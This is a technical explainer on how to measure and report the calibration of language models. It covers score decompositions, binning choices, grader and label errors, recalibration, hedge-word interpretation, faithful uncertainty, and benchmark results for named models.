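| AUROC | 0.555 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model does slightly better than somebody who always says 50% under the Brier score, but worse under the logarithmic score, which penalizes the three wrong answers at 0.9 more heavily. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but the rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently.

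### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. In the notation of Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, the score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. For the model it is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.02. Despite the name, lower is better, and a calibrated forecaster gets 0.
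- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 0.65. It is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.0025. Higher is better, and a forecaster who always gives the same number gets 0.
- Uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. It depends only on how many of the answers are right, and equals the score of somebody who always states that share.

The three terms give a score of 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. The model does worse than the constant forecaster, which scores 0.2275, because miscalibration adds eight times as much to its score as discrimination subtracts. Correcting the confidences perfectly would lower the score to 0.225, only 0.0025 better than the constant forecaster. This model needs to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which can't be inferred from its ECE of 0.10.

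Siegert calls a forecast useful when its resolution exceeds its reliability term, and gives an example in which one bad probability is enough to fail that test. Six kinds of day are equally common, with true chances of rain of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. A forecaster gets the first five exactly right but says 100% on the last. The reliability term is then 0.034 and the resolution 0.029, so always saying 30% would score better.

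*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that every strictly proper score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms. For the model's logarithmic score, reliability is 0.0768, resolution is 0.0055 and uncertainty is 0.6474.

The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different tests can't be compared directly. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of situations. On a test where 95% of the claims are true, always answering 0.95 earns a score of 0.0475. That looks far better than 0.225, but it requires no knowledge of any individual claim.

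The same problem can arise when two models answer the same questions, if each is scored on its own answers. The more accurate model has more right answers, so it usually has a lower uncertainty term. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't strictly mean better calibration. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, point out that the model with the lower squared error may be less well calibrated. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, nevertheless score models on their own answers and call the one with the lowest Brier score the best calibrated. Reporting the reliability term separately, or having both models judge the same fixed claims, avoids the confusion.

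A common alternative is the skill score, 1 − Brier/uncertainty, which is 0 for the constant forecaster and 1 for a perfect one. The model's skill score is −0.08. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, although with this one the gain from dishonest forecasting becomes negligible when there are many forecasts.

### The choice of bins

Small changes in confidence can produce large changes in ECE. Suppose the model had given 0.601 to the six right answers in its lower group and 0.599 to the four wrong ones. If the boundary between two bins is at 0.6, one bin now contains only the wrong answers, with a gap of 0.599, and the other only the right answers, with a gap of 0.399. ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.34, even though no confidence moved by more than 0.001 and the new confidences are more informative.

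Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE avoids this because it uses no bins. For each answer, it subtracts the confidence from the outcome and spreads the difference over nearby confidence values as a bell curve, reflecting back any part that would extend past 0 or 1. It averages these curves, so opposite differences at almost the same confidence cancel. It then measures the total area between the averaged curve and zero, counting area below zero as positive. The twenty answers get a smooth ECE of 0.10 both before and after the change of 0.001.

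Smooth ECE depends on the width of the bell curve, which the method sets equal to the resulting error. A program can search for this width because widening the curve never raises the error. Some researchers fix the width instead. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses 0.05 to stay close to ordinary binned ECE. Because papers can set the width differently, their smooth ECEs may not be the same quantity.

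People who prefer bins have a few remedies. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, because bins of equal width can end up nearly empty. Michael and colleagues add a separate bin for a confidence of exactly 1.0, because language models state that value often. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to the ECE. With ten bins, an ECE of 0.03 becomes 0.13, which is best read as a cautious upper limit.

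The choice of bins often doesn't change the conclusion. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed ECE with 5 to 25 bins, and two models were always much worse calibrated in other languages than in English. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that models ranked in the same order under four binning schemes. Changing the bins probably won't remove a large difference between models, but it may remove a difference of 0.01.

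### How many answers are enough?

With seven right answers out of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for long-run accuracy runs from 35% to 93%, which includes the model's stated confidence of 90%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 90% confidence in each answer would get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time. With 70 right out of 100, the interval would be 60% to 79%, and the overconfidence would be clear.

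Chance also pushes ECE upwards in small samples. Gaps in either direction count as positive, so they can't cancel between bins. If the model's 0.9s and 0.6s were both exactly right in the long run, twenty answers like these would still produce an average ECE of about 0.095, almost the 0.10 observed. With 2,000 answers, that average would fall to about 0.01. Bootstrapping, which resamples the answers to get an interval, shows how much the ECE varies but doesn't remove this bias.

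The Brier components are biased too, and Siegert describes a correction due to Ferro and Fricker. For each group of n answers, k of which are right, calculate k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). The correction is the sum of these values divided by the total number of answers, and it is subtracted from the reliability term. For the model it is (21/90 + 24/90)/20 = 0.025. Subtracting it from 0.02 gives −0.005. A squared gap can't be negative, but this result means that chance could account for all the apparent miscalibration. The corrected resolution is negative as well. The example illustrates the formulas, but twenty answers are too few to learn much about the model.

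### When the outcomes themselves are wrong

All these scores assume that somebody knows which claims are true. Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of true-or-false claims are wrong, at random. If a model gives 0.99 to some claims and 99% of them are true, only about 94% will be labeled true, and the model will look overconfident by five points. At 0.6, the same error rate makes a calibrated model look overconfident by only one point. Label errors therefore distort the results most for claims like "Canberra is the capital of Australia", about which a good model should be nearly certain. Someone should check the confident "mistakes" by hand before counting them against the model, and check some of the confident "successes" too, because correcting only the mistakes would make the model look better than it is.

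Free-form answers need a grader, since "exenatide" and "the drug was exenatide" are equally right. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, left free-form questions out of their results because they found paraphrases hard to judge. Researchers can now grade these answers with another language model, but its mistakes distort the reliability diagram. If the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, answers that are right 90% of the time will appear right 83% of the time, and answers that are right 30% of the time will appear right 41%. A calibrated model then looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom.

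If people regrade a few hundred answers, they can estimate the grader's two error rates and correct for them. In this case, (0.83 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) recovers 0.90. The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same at every level of confidence. This assumption fails if the grader and the model learned the same misconception, because the grader will then accept wrong answers where the model is most confident.

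Scores can also mislead when a model saw the questions in training, even if the labels are correct. The model can recall those answers with high confidence, so its score won't show how well it does on questions it hasn't seen. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 new questions without a language model's help, checked the answers by calculation or against primary sources, and kept the questions private. This method limits the number of questions. Each of their four categories has 50, so an accuracy near 50% in one category is uncertain by about 14 points either way. They asked each question three times, but repetition isn't a substitute for more questions.

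### Opposite errors that cancel

As in the earlier example of capital cities and drug trials, a model can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident about one subject. The ten answers at 0.6 would also look calibrated if all five about capitals were right and only one of the five about trials was, since that still makes six out of ten.

Detommaso and colleagues address this problem with multicalibration, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every group on a list as well as overall. They form the groups by clustering similar questions or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. A question can belong to more than one group, such as "about mathematics" and "at high-school level", so correcting one group can disturb the calibration of another. The algorithm therefore repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes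 the most error and moves the confidence there to the observed accuracy, until no large error remains.

Splitting answers by subject may not be enough to reveal miscalibration. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined answers about computer security that a predictor, already calibrated by topic, had rated between 70% and 80% likely to be right. Average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the remaining answers, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

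Adding groups based on such features of the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, compared with using topics alone. The experiment used one model, Qwen3-8B. The method also needs the written reasoning, which some providers don't reveal.

More groups also mean fewer answers in each. With 20 topics and 10 levels of confidence, 2,000 answers leave an average of ten per combination, too few to reliably distinguish 70% accuracy from 90%. Detommaso and colleagues warn that these methods can overfit for this reason. It seems sensible to begin with the few subjects where a mistake would matter most.

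### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Recalibration applies a rule that converts a model's confidences into better-calibrated ones without changing the model. Researchers fit the rule on questions with known answers and then test it on other questions.

Temperature scaling adjusts confidences using a single number, T. It converts a confidence p into the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by T and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. People usually choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on the labelled questions, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest of the methods it compared and often the most effective.

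For the twenty answers, the best T is about 2.44, which turns 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.6 into 0.54. ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.035. It doesn't reach zero because a single T can't lower the 0.9s without also lowering the 0.6s, which were already well calibrated.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It finds the best-fitting rule that never gives an answer a lower new confidence than an answer that started with less. Here it turns 0.9 into 0.7 and leaves 0.6 alone. If 8 of the ten answers at 0.6 had been right, the less confident group would have been right more often, so the method would have merged the groups and given all twenty answers 0.75. Isotonic regression needs more data because each step of the rule depends on the answers near it.

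Isotonic regression gives an ECE of exactly 0 on these twenty answers because it took its probabilities from the frequencies in those same answers. Testing its calibration therefore requires held-out questions. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) showed that, even on held-out questions, binned ECE can underestimate the calibration error of methods that output a continuous range of values.

Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression improves discrimination much. Temperature scaling keeps the claims in the same order, so the model's AUROC stays at 0.555, and isotonic regression can only add ties. With several answer options, temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first, but it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Recalibration can therefore remove the 0.02 loss from miscalibration, but it can't increase the 0.0025 gain from resolution.

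#### New kinds of question

A correction fitted on one kind of question can be wrong for another. Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.35 on one collection of question sets, but the sets they tested on needed only 1.13, so the correction made an overconfident model underconfident. Their models were from 2020, but Michael and colleagues found that calibration also depended on the question set in eleven newer models, which tended to be overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones. If someone fits a temperature of 2.44 on hard questions and applies it to easy ones, where answers given with 0.9 confidence are right 95% of the time, the confidence falls to 0.71 and the error grows from 5 percentage points to 24.

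The share of true claims can also change. A correction fitted on a model's own answers, most of which are right, will probably give internet rumours probabilities that are too high.

Corrections fitted on one set of tasks sometimes work on others. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* fitted one temperature per model on pilot tasks and tested it on other tasks. With this correction, several inexpensive models were as well calibrated as leading ones. All the tasks involved labelling text, though, so the new tasks were not very different from the pilot tasks.

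### Checking a published calibration claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model has an ECE of 0.03. Before relying on that figure, a reader can check the following.

- **Claims and confidence.** A stated percentage for a model's own best answer is different from P(True) for claims written by other people, and a result for one may not hold for the other.
- **The constant forecaster.** The report should give a Brier or logarithmic score, and compare it with the score for always stating the overall accuracy. For four-option questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use 0.1875 as their baseline, the expected Brier score for guessing at random and saying 25%.
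- **Discrimination.** Without an AUROC or a resolution term, an ECE of 0.03 is compatible with giving every answer the same number.
- **Sample size.** Look for the number of answers in each bin and an interval around the ECE. With a few hundred answers, a perfectly calibrated model could easily score 0.03 by chance.
- **Missing answers.** ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess at 25%, because dropping refusals would flatter models that refuse the hard questions.
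- **Answer key and grader.** Somebody should have checked a sample of both by hand, including answers that the grader accepted.
- **Exposure.** If the questions were public before the model's training data ends, the result may not apply to new ones.
- **Recalibration.** If the company applied a correction, it should say which questions it used to fit it and how different the test questions were.
- **Subjects.** A doctor needs the figure for medical questions, with enough of them to mean something, and can't infer it from the average.

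## Scoring confidence in answers written as prose

Most chatbot users never ask for a probability. They get a few paragraphs in which only an occasional statement includes a word like "probably". To score such an answer, an evaluator splits it into claims, estimates how much confidence the wording of each one conveys, checks which are true, and then calculates a Brier score or calibration error as usual.

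### A four-sentence answer

Suppose a model gives this invented reply to a question about GLP-1 drugs and alcohol:

> Doctors use semaglutide to treat diabetes and obesity. The first randomized trial of a GLP-1 drug for alcohol use disorder tested exenatide and succeeded on its main drinking outcome. It is highly likely that a later trial found that heavy drinking days fell more on semaglutide than on a placebo. Any benefit probably comes from the drug's effect on reward in the brain.

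Each claim should make one checkable assertion and be understandable without the rest of the answer, according to *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026). The reply's first two sentences contain two claims each, so the reply has six. The splitter, usually another language model, should also remove the hedge from each claim and record it separately. Otherwise a fact-checker may mark "the benefit probably comes from reward" as true merely because it is plausible.

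The next step is to assign each hedge a probability. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the median probabilities that people gave in a survey, including 90% for "highly likely" and 70% for "probably". *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) assigns 100% confidence to statements without a hedge.

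| Claim | Wording | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide treats diabetes | no hedge | 1.0 | true | 0 |
| Semaglutide treats obesity | no hedge | 1.0 | true | 0 |
| The first trial tested exenatide | no hedge | 1.0 | true | 0 |
| The first trial succeeded on its main drinking outcome | no hedge | 1.0 | false | 1 |
| A later trial found a larger fall on semaglutide | "highly likely" | 0.9 | true | 0.01 |
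| Any benefit comes from the effect on reward | "probably" | 0.7 | unsettled | none |

Nobody knows yet whether the last claim is true, so it gets no score. The other five have a Brier score of 1.01 / 5 = 0.202. Their average confidence is 0.98 and four of the five are true, so the answer is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Nearly all of the error comes from the false claim that the trial succeeded, which the model stated without a hedge. If the model had written that the trial "probably" succeeded, the score would have been 0.10.

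Five claims are far too few to judge a model, so researchers pool claims from hundreds of answers. Instead of splitting answers into claims, the method described in *LoVeC* (2025) gives each sentence one confidence score, which takes less computation and is easier for people to read. However, a sentence can be half right, like the second one above, and then it can't be marked simply correct or incorrect.

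### What "likely" means to people and to models

The conversion table affects the result. Band and colleagues take theirs from an older study of people, in which "likely" means 75% and "unlikely" means 15%, compared with 70% and 20% in the survey. Differences of 5 points won't change the result much, but it is best to choose the table before seeing the scores.

Models may not attach the same numbers to words for likelihood as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions. They compared the replies with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but their numbers for the other words tended to be higher. The largest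 gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance, and others about 50%.

The models also gave higher numbers than people to "unlikely" and "improbable". If a model uses "unlikely" for a 30% chance of side effects, a patient who takes the word to mean 15% or 20% will be too reassured, even if 30% is correct.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points on average, which is worse than they would have done by answering 50 every time.

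These tests show how models interpret words in isolation, which may differ from how they use them in answers. To study this use, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase, and used it to convert the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into numbers. These numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

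Duan and colleagues then fitted a new number to each phrase, based on whether the model's answers were right when it used that phrase. They kept the numbers for rare phrases close to those of similar phrases. The fitted numbers did much better than other methods that need only one answer, and about as well as methods that sample many.

A fitted table helps a developer extract information from a model's hedges. It is the wrong table for judging how well an answer informs its readers, because they don't know the fitted numbers. If a model is right only half the time when it writes "very likely", the fitted table will give that phrase a value of about 0.5, and the model will look calibrated even though its readers are misled.

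### Faithful to the truth or to the model

Researchers compare the confidence expressed in an answer's wording either with the truth, as in the table above, or with the model's internal confidence. Wording that matches internal confidence is often called faithful uncertainty.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, score the match like this:

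faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim, judging only from the answer. Internal confidence is estimated as the share of answers that don't contradict the claim when the model is asked the same question 20 more times.

Suppose resampling gives internal confidences of 1, 1, 0.6, 1, 0.8 and 0.5 for the six claims in the example. The gaps are then 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the faithfulness score is 0.88. This score includes the unsettled claim about reward, since the formula doesn't depend on whether the claims are true.

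The second sentence scores differently on the two targets. "The first trial tested exenatide" is true, so stating it without a hedge adds no Brier penalty, but doing so is unfaithful because four in ten new answers name another drug. The model repeats the false claim "The first trial succeeded" in every new answer, so stating that without a hedge is perfectly faithful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. They argue that faithfulness is easier to achieve than never being wrong, because it depends only on the model's own state.

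That seems right, but a patient deciding about a drug needs to know whether the claim is true, and a faithful answer only indicates whether the model would repeat it. Faithfulness is probably most useful for finding the cause of an error. If the model's internal confidence was 0.6 and it wrote no hedge, better wording would have helped, but if its confidence was 1, the model's knowledge has to change.

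#### How faithful are current models?

Yona and colleagues tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their answers varied a lot between samples. The main score gives every level of internal confidence equal weight, so a model that never hedges should get about 0.5, and these models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.6, and the hedges were only weakly related to internal confidence.

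Later studies mostly agree. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on 10 question sets and found that asking models to hedge helped only a little. Some methods for matching confidence to accuracy made faithfulness worse. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved it by up to 61%. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, also found that hedges don't reflect how much a model's answers vary, and reduced the problem with further training. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) covers seven models that write out their reasoning before answering, and reports that training them to reason did not by itself make their wording more faithful.

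Both halves of the formula, the confidence an answer's wording expresses and the model's internal confidence, are hard to measure. Liu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of hedges with people's. The correlation was 0.21 for the scoring setup from the 2024 study and 0.67 for their own. This casts some doubt on the exact 2024 scores for hedged answers, but not on the finding that models never hedged unless asked. Internal confidence may be harder to measure. The study of reasoning models estimated it in three ways and got different faithfulness results for the same text, so a model may not have a single internal confidence for its wording to match.

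In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured stated confidence with numbers instead of wording. They asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence in their answers to eight classification tasks from 0 to 10. They compared these ratings with the models' internal confidence, the probabilities the models gave to the tokens of their chosen answers. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings but weakened the correlation. Telling models to reflect their internal probabilities had no significant effect.

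The correlation between a model's self-rating and its token probabilities is low partly because both are often close to their maximum, which leaves little variation to compare. The low correlation doesn't show which is more accurate, but it is good evidence against treating the self-rating as a readout of the token probabilities.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, if doctors read the model's paragraphs about patients' illnesses and give certain diagnoses a 60% chance, about 60% of those diagnoses should be correct. This definition doesn't require giving every phrase an official meaning.

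The test used trivia questions rewritten as requests for a paragraph on the topic. A reader then saw the paragraph and the original question, picked the most likely answer and gave it a probability. Readers had to ignore what they already knew so that the score would reflect the text.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to do well on this test in two steps. In the first, Llama wrote eight paragraphs on each topic, and another model merged them into one that stated confidence in each claim based on how many of the eight made it. The researchers trained Llama to write such merged paragraphs directly. In the second step, they rewarded it based on the logarithmic score of a simulated reader's forecast.

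Human readers judged paragraphs on about 1,000 questions:

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Readers' calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After the first step | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| After both steps | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The 0.404 equals the share of wrong answers because readers are assumed to treat unhedged text as certain. Almost any hedging would have lowered it, and the first step brought most of the improvement. But the trained model used a wide range of confidence levels rather than one average figure, and accuracy roughly followed them.

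The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. On biomedical questions, with a simulated reader, the error fell from 0.620 to 0.342, which is still too high for the answers to be a good basis for medical decisions. Many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which are easy to read, so the experiment shows less about whether readers can make good forecasts from words like "probably".

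A reader's forecast covers only one question per paragraph, so Band and colleagues also split 500 biographies into claims and scored each claim. Calibration error fell from 0.601 to 0.266, and accuracy rose from 39.9% to 46.8%. Accuracy had already risen after the first step, and they attribute that rise to claims that were vaguer but still correct. The results call for some caution, because a vague biography can score well without telling the reader much.

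### How prose gets a better score than it deserves

An answer can score better by leaving out risky claims. Deleting the second sentence of the GLP-1 answer improves its Brier score from 0.202 to 0.003, but the reader no longer learns which drug the first trial tested. Yona and colleagues exclude questions the model declines to answer. These made up about 1% of questions with the ordinary prompt and 10% when the prompt asked for hedges. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats covering the question as a goal alongside being correct. One way to measure coverage is to list in advance the facts a good answer should contain and report how many are missing.

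A model can also hedge everything equally. If every claim in the example had a "probably", the Brier score would improve from 0.202 to 0.17, but the hedges wouldn't help a reader find the mistake. Yona, Geva and Matias propose faithfulness as the remedy, but the main faithfulness score from 2024 has a similar weakness. When all levels of internal confidence count equally, a model that calls every answer a toss-up is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75, higher than any model in that study. Researchers should also report whether hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones, or whether hedges become more common as internal confidence falls.

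Errors in splitting can improve or worsen a model's score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that a splitter may add claims or omit false ones, and that splitting the same text more finely can change its score. If a splitter adds three trivial truths to the example, such as "semaglutide is a drug", the Brier score improves from 0.202 to 0.126. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes splitters that alter a claim, so that a false statement passes as true.

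These errors may be minor when the splitter is good. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 pieces of text by hand and found splitting errors in 11. Correcting them changed the scores of those 11 pieces by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 averaged over all 120. The errors could be larger with a different splitter or subject, so this check is worth repeating.

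Finally, claims from the same answer are often not independent. If a model confuses the exenatide trial with another one and then gives the wrong trial's size, length and location, that one mistake produces three errors. If answers contain ten claims each and the correlation between outcomes within an answer is 0.3, then 1,000 claims from 100 answers give only about as much information as 270 independent claims. A confidence interval that treats all 1,000 as independent will be much too narrow. Resampling whole answers instead of single claims avoids this.

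Dependence between claims also matters to a reader who needs the whole answer to be right. Six independent claims at 0.9 are all true only 53% of the time, but if they all depend on the same fact, the figure could be as high as 90%. The reader can't tell which case applies from the confidence in each claim alone.

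## How well current models know when they are right

Tests of named models from 2025 and 2026 mostly show overconfidence, but the amount depends heavily on how hard the questions are. On easy questions, many models are right more often than their stated confidence suggests.

### Eleven models, six sets of questions

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of them newer than mid-2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the paper's results for each question set by the number of questions lowers these figures to 81% and 72%, but the gap is still 9 points.

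That gap combines errors in opposite directions. These are averages over the eleven models, with the most overconfident results first:

| Question set | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 84% | 59% |
| Ready-made answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LifeEval (lifespans) | 61% | 53% |
| Science questions | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |

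The logic puzzles come from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Four models solved about 96% of them, and their stated confidence averaged 94%. The other seven solved 37%, with an average stated confidence of 78%. Accuracy therefore differed by 59 points between the two groups, but confidence differed by only 16. All eleven models answered the same 86 puzzles, so the topic can't explain the difference.

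The prompt presented each ready-made answer as the model's own. Only 52% of these answers were true, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average confidence of 96%, while OpenAI's o3 gave them 54%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own, so the prompt may have caused some of this overconfidence.

### LifeEval: questions with a known probability

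Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to get around the problem that a single outcome reveals little about a stated probability. A typical question states that an American man has lived to at least 25, asks for his age at death, and asks how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. From these, the researchers calculate the probability that a guess is close enough:

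probability = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here k is the guess and r is the allowed error in years. S(i) is the chance that a person who has reached the starting age lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. This gives a true probability to compare with each stated confidence, so nobody has to wait for an outcome.

The researchers varied the difficulty without changing the task by using different sexes, starting ages and allowed errors (1, 5, 10 or 20 years). With an allowed error of 1 year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With an allowed error of 20 years, the stated probability averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

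Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated than chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for chat models, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, against 0.48. The line between the two groups is blurred, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper classes as a chat model, solved 96.5% of the logic puzzles, as many as the best reasoning models.

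Some of the models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check all 8,261 replies for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 22% of them, and in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among replies with no such signs, reasoning models still had a lower average ECE than chat models (0.044 compared with 0.133), but three of the five reasoning models had fewer than 50 replies left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 provide better evidence, because they almost never showed strong signs of recalling the tables, yet their ECEs on the full set were 0.040 and 0.063, lower than any chat model's.

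### Is the hard-easy effect just noise?

Psychologists found in the 1970s that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls by less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones will give both the same confidence. As in the earlier example of capital cities and drug trials, it can then be calibrated overall but overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. So a model can show the hard-easy effect without any general tendency to give high numbers.

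Michael and colleagues measured the effect on LifeEval by fitting a line that relates overconfidence to difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the true probability, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. So when the best achievable probability falls by 10 points, confidence falls by roughly 8 points in a reasoning model and by less than 3 in a chat model. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence stayed around 80% however hard the question was.

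These results rule out one version of the noise explanation. On an ordinary test, bad luck on a set of questions can make the questions look harder than they are and the model's confidence look too high. Luck can't have this effect on LifeEval, because the life tables determine the difficulty.

The chat models also had information about the difficulty, because the prompt states the allowed error. An error of 1 year either way covers three ages. For 34% to be correct, about one death in nine would have to occur at each of those ages, far too many for someone who might die at any age from 25 to 100. The noise probably arises when a model turns its information into a number. Chat models may often fall back on familiar figures, since they gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

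If noise only pulled confidence towards a model's average accuracy, the errors on hard and easy questions would cancel out. This seems to explain the reasoning models well, since their errors nearly cancel out, with an average of 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy on LifeEval. It doesn't fully explain the chat models, which averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Their confidence might be pulled towards the higher accuracy they achieve on ordinary questions, or they might give high numbers to everything, and the LifeEval results don't show which.

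The hard-easy effect also makes the overall figure of 9 points hard to interpret. With more reading comprehension questions and fewer true-or-false questions, the same eleven models could have looked calibrated or even underconfident.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen models, some of them newer, on ConfidenceBench, their set of 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of these describe physical situations, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom that somebody turns upside down. Another quarter are calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. The third kind asks for a single word from a well-known book, for example the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

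Five of the fifteen models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 expected from honest guessing. The table shows eight of the models and the one human tester. The last column is the skill score, calculated from the published Brier scores and accuracies. A model that always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence would score 0.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.44 |
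| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.28 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | −0.48 |

The two best models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro got more answers right, while Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings were a bigger improvement over giving every answer the same confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than an honest guesser, but its confidence was still somewhat informative.

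Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. Its score at high effort was 0.121, too close to the standard score to rank the two. Newer models weren't always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that frontier models can match or exceed the human baseline, but that baseline is one volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer also has the highest skill score in the table. With 200 questions, chance alone probably moves a Brier score by 0.01 or more, so the top three can't be separated.

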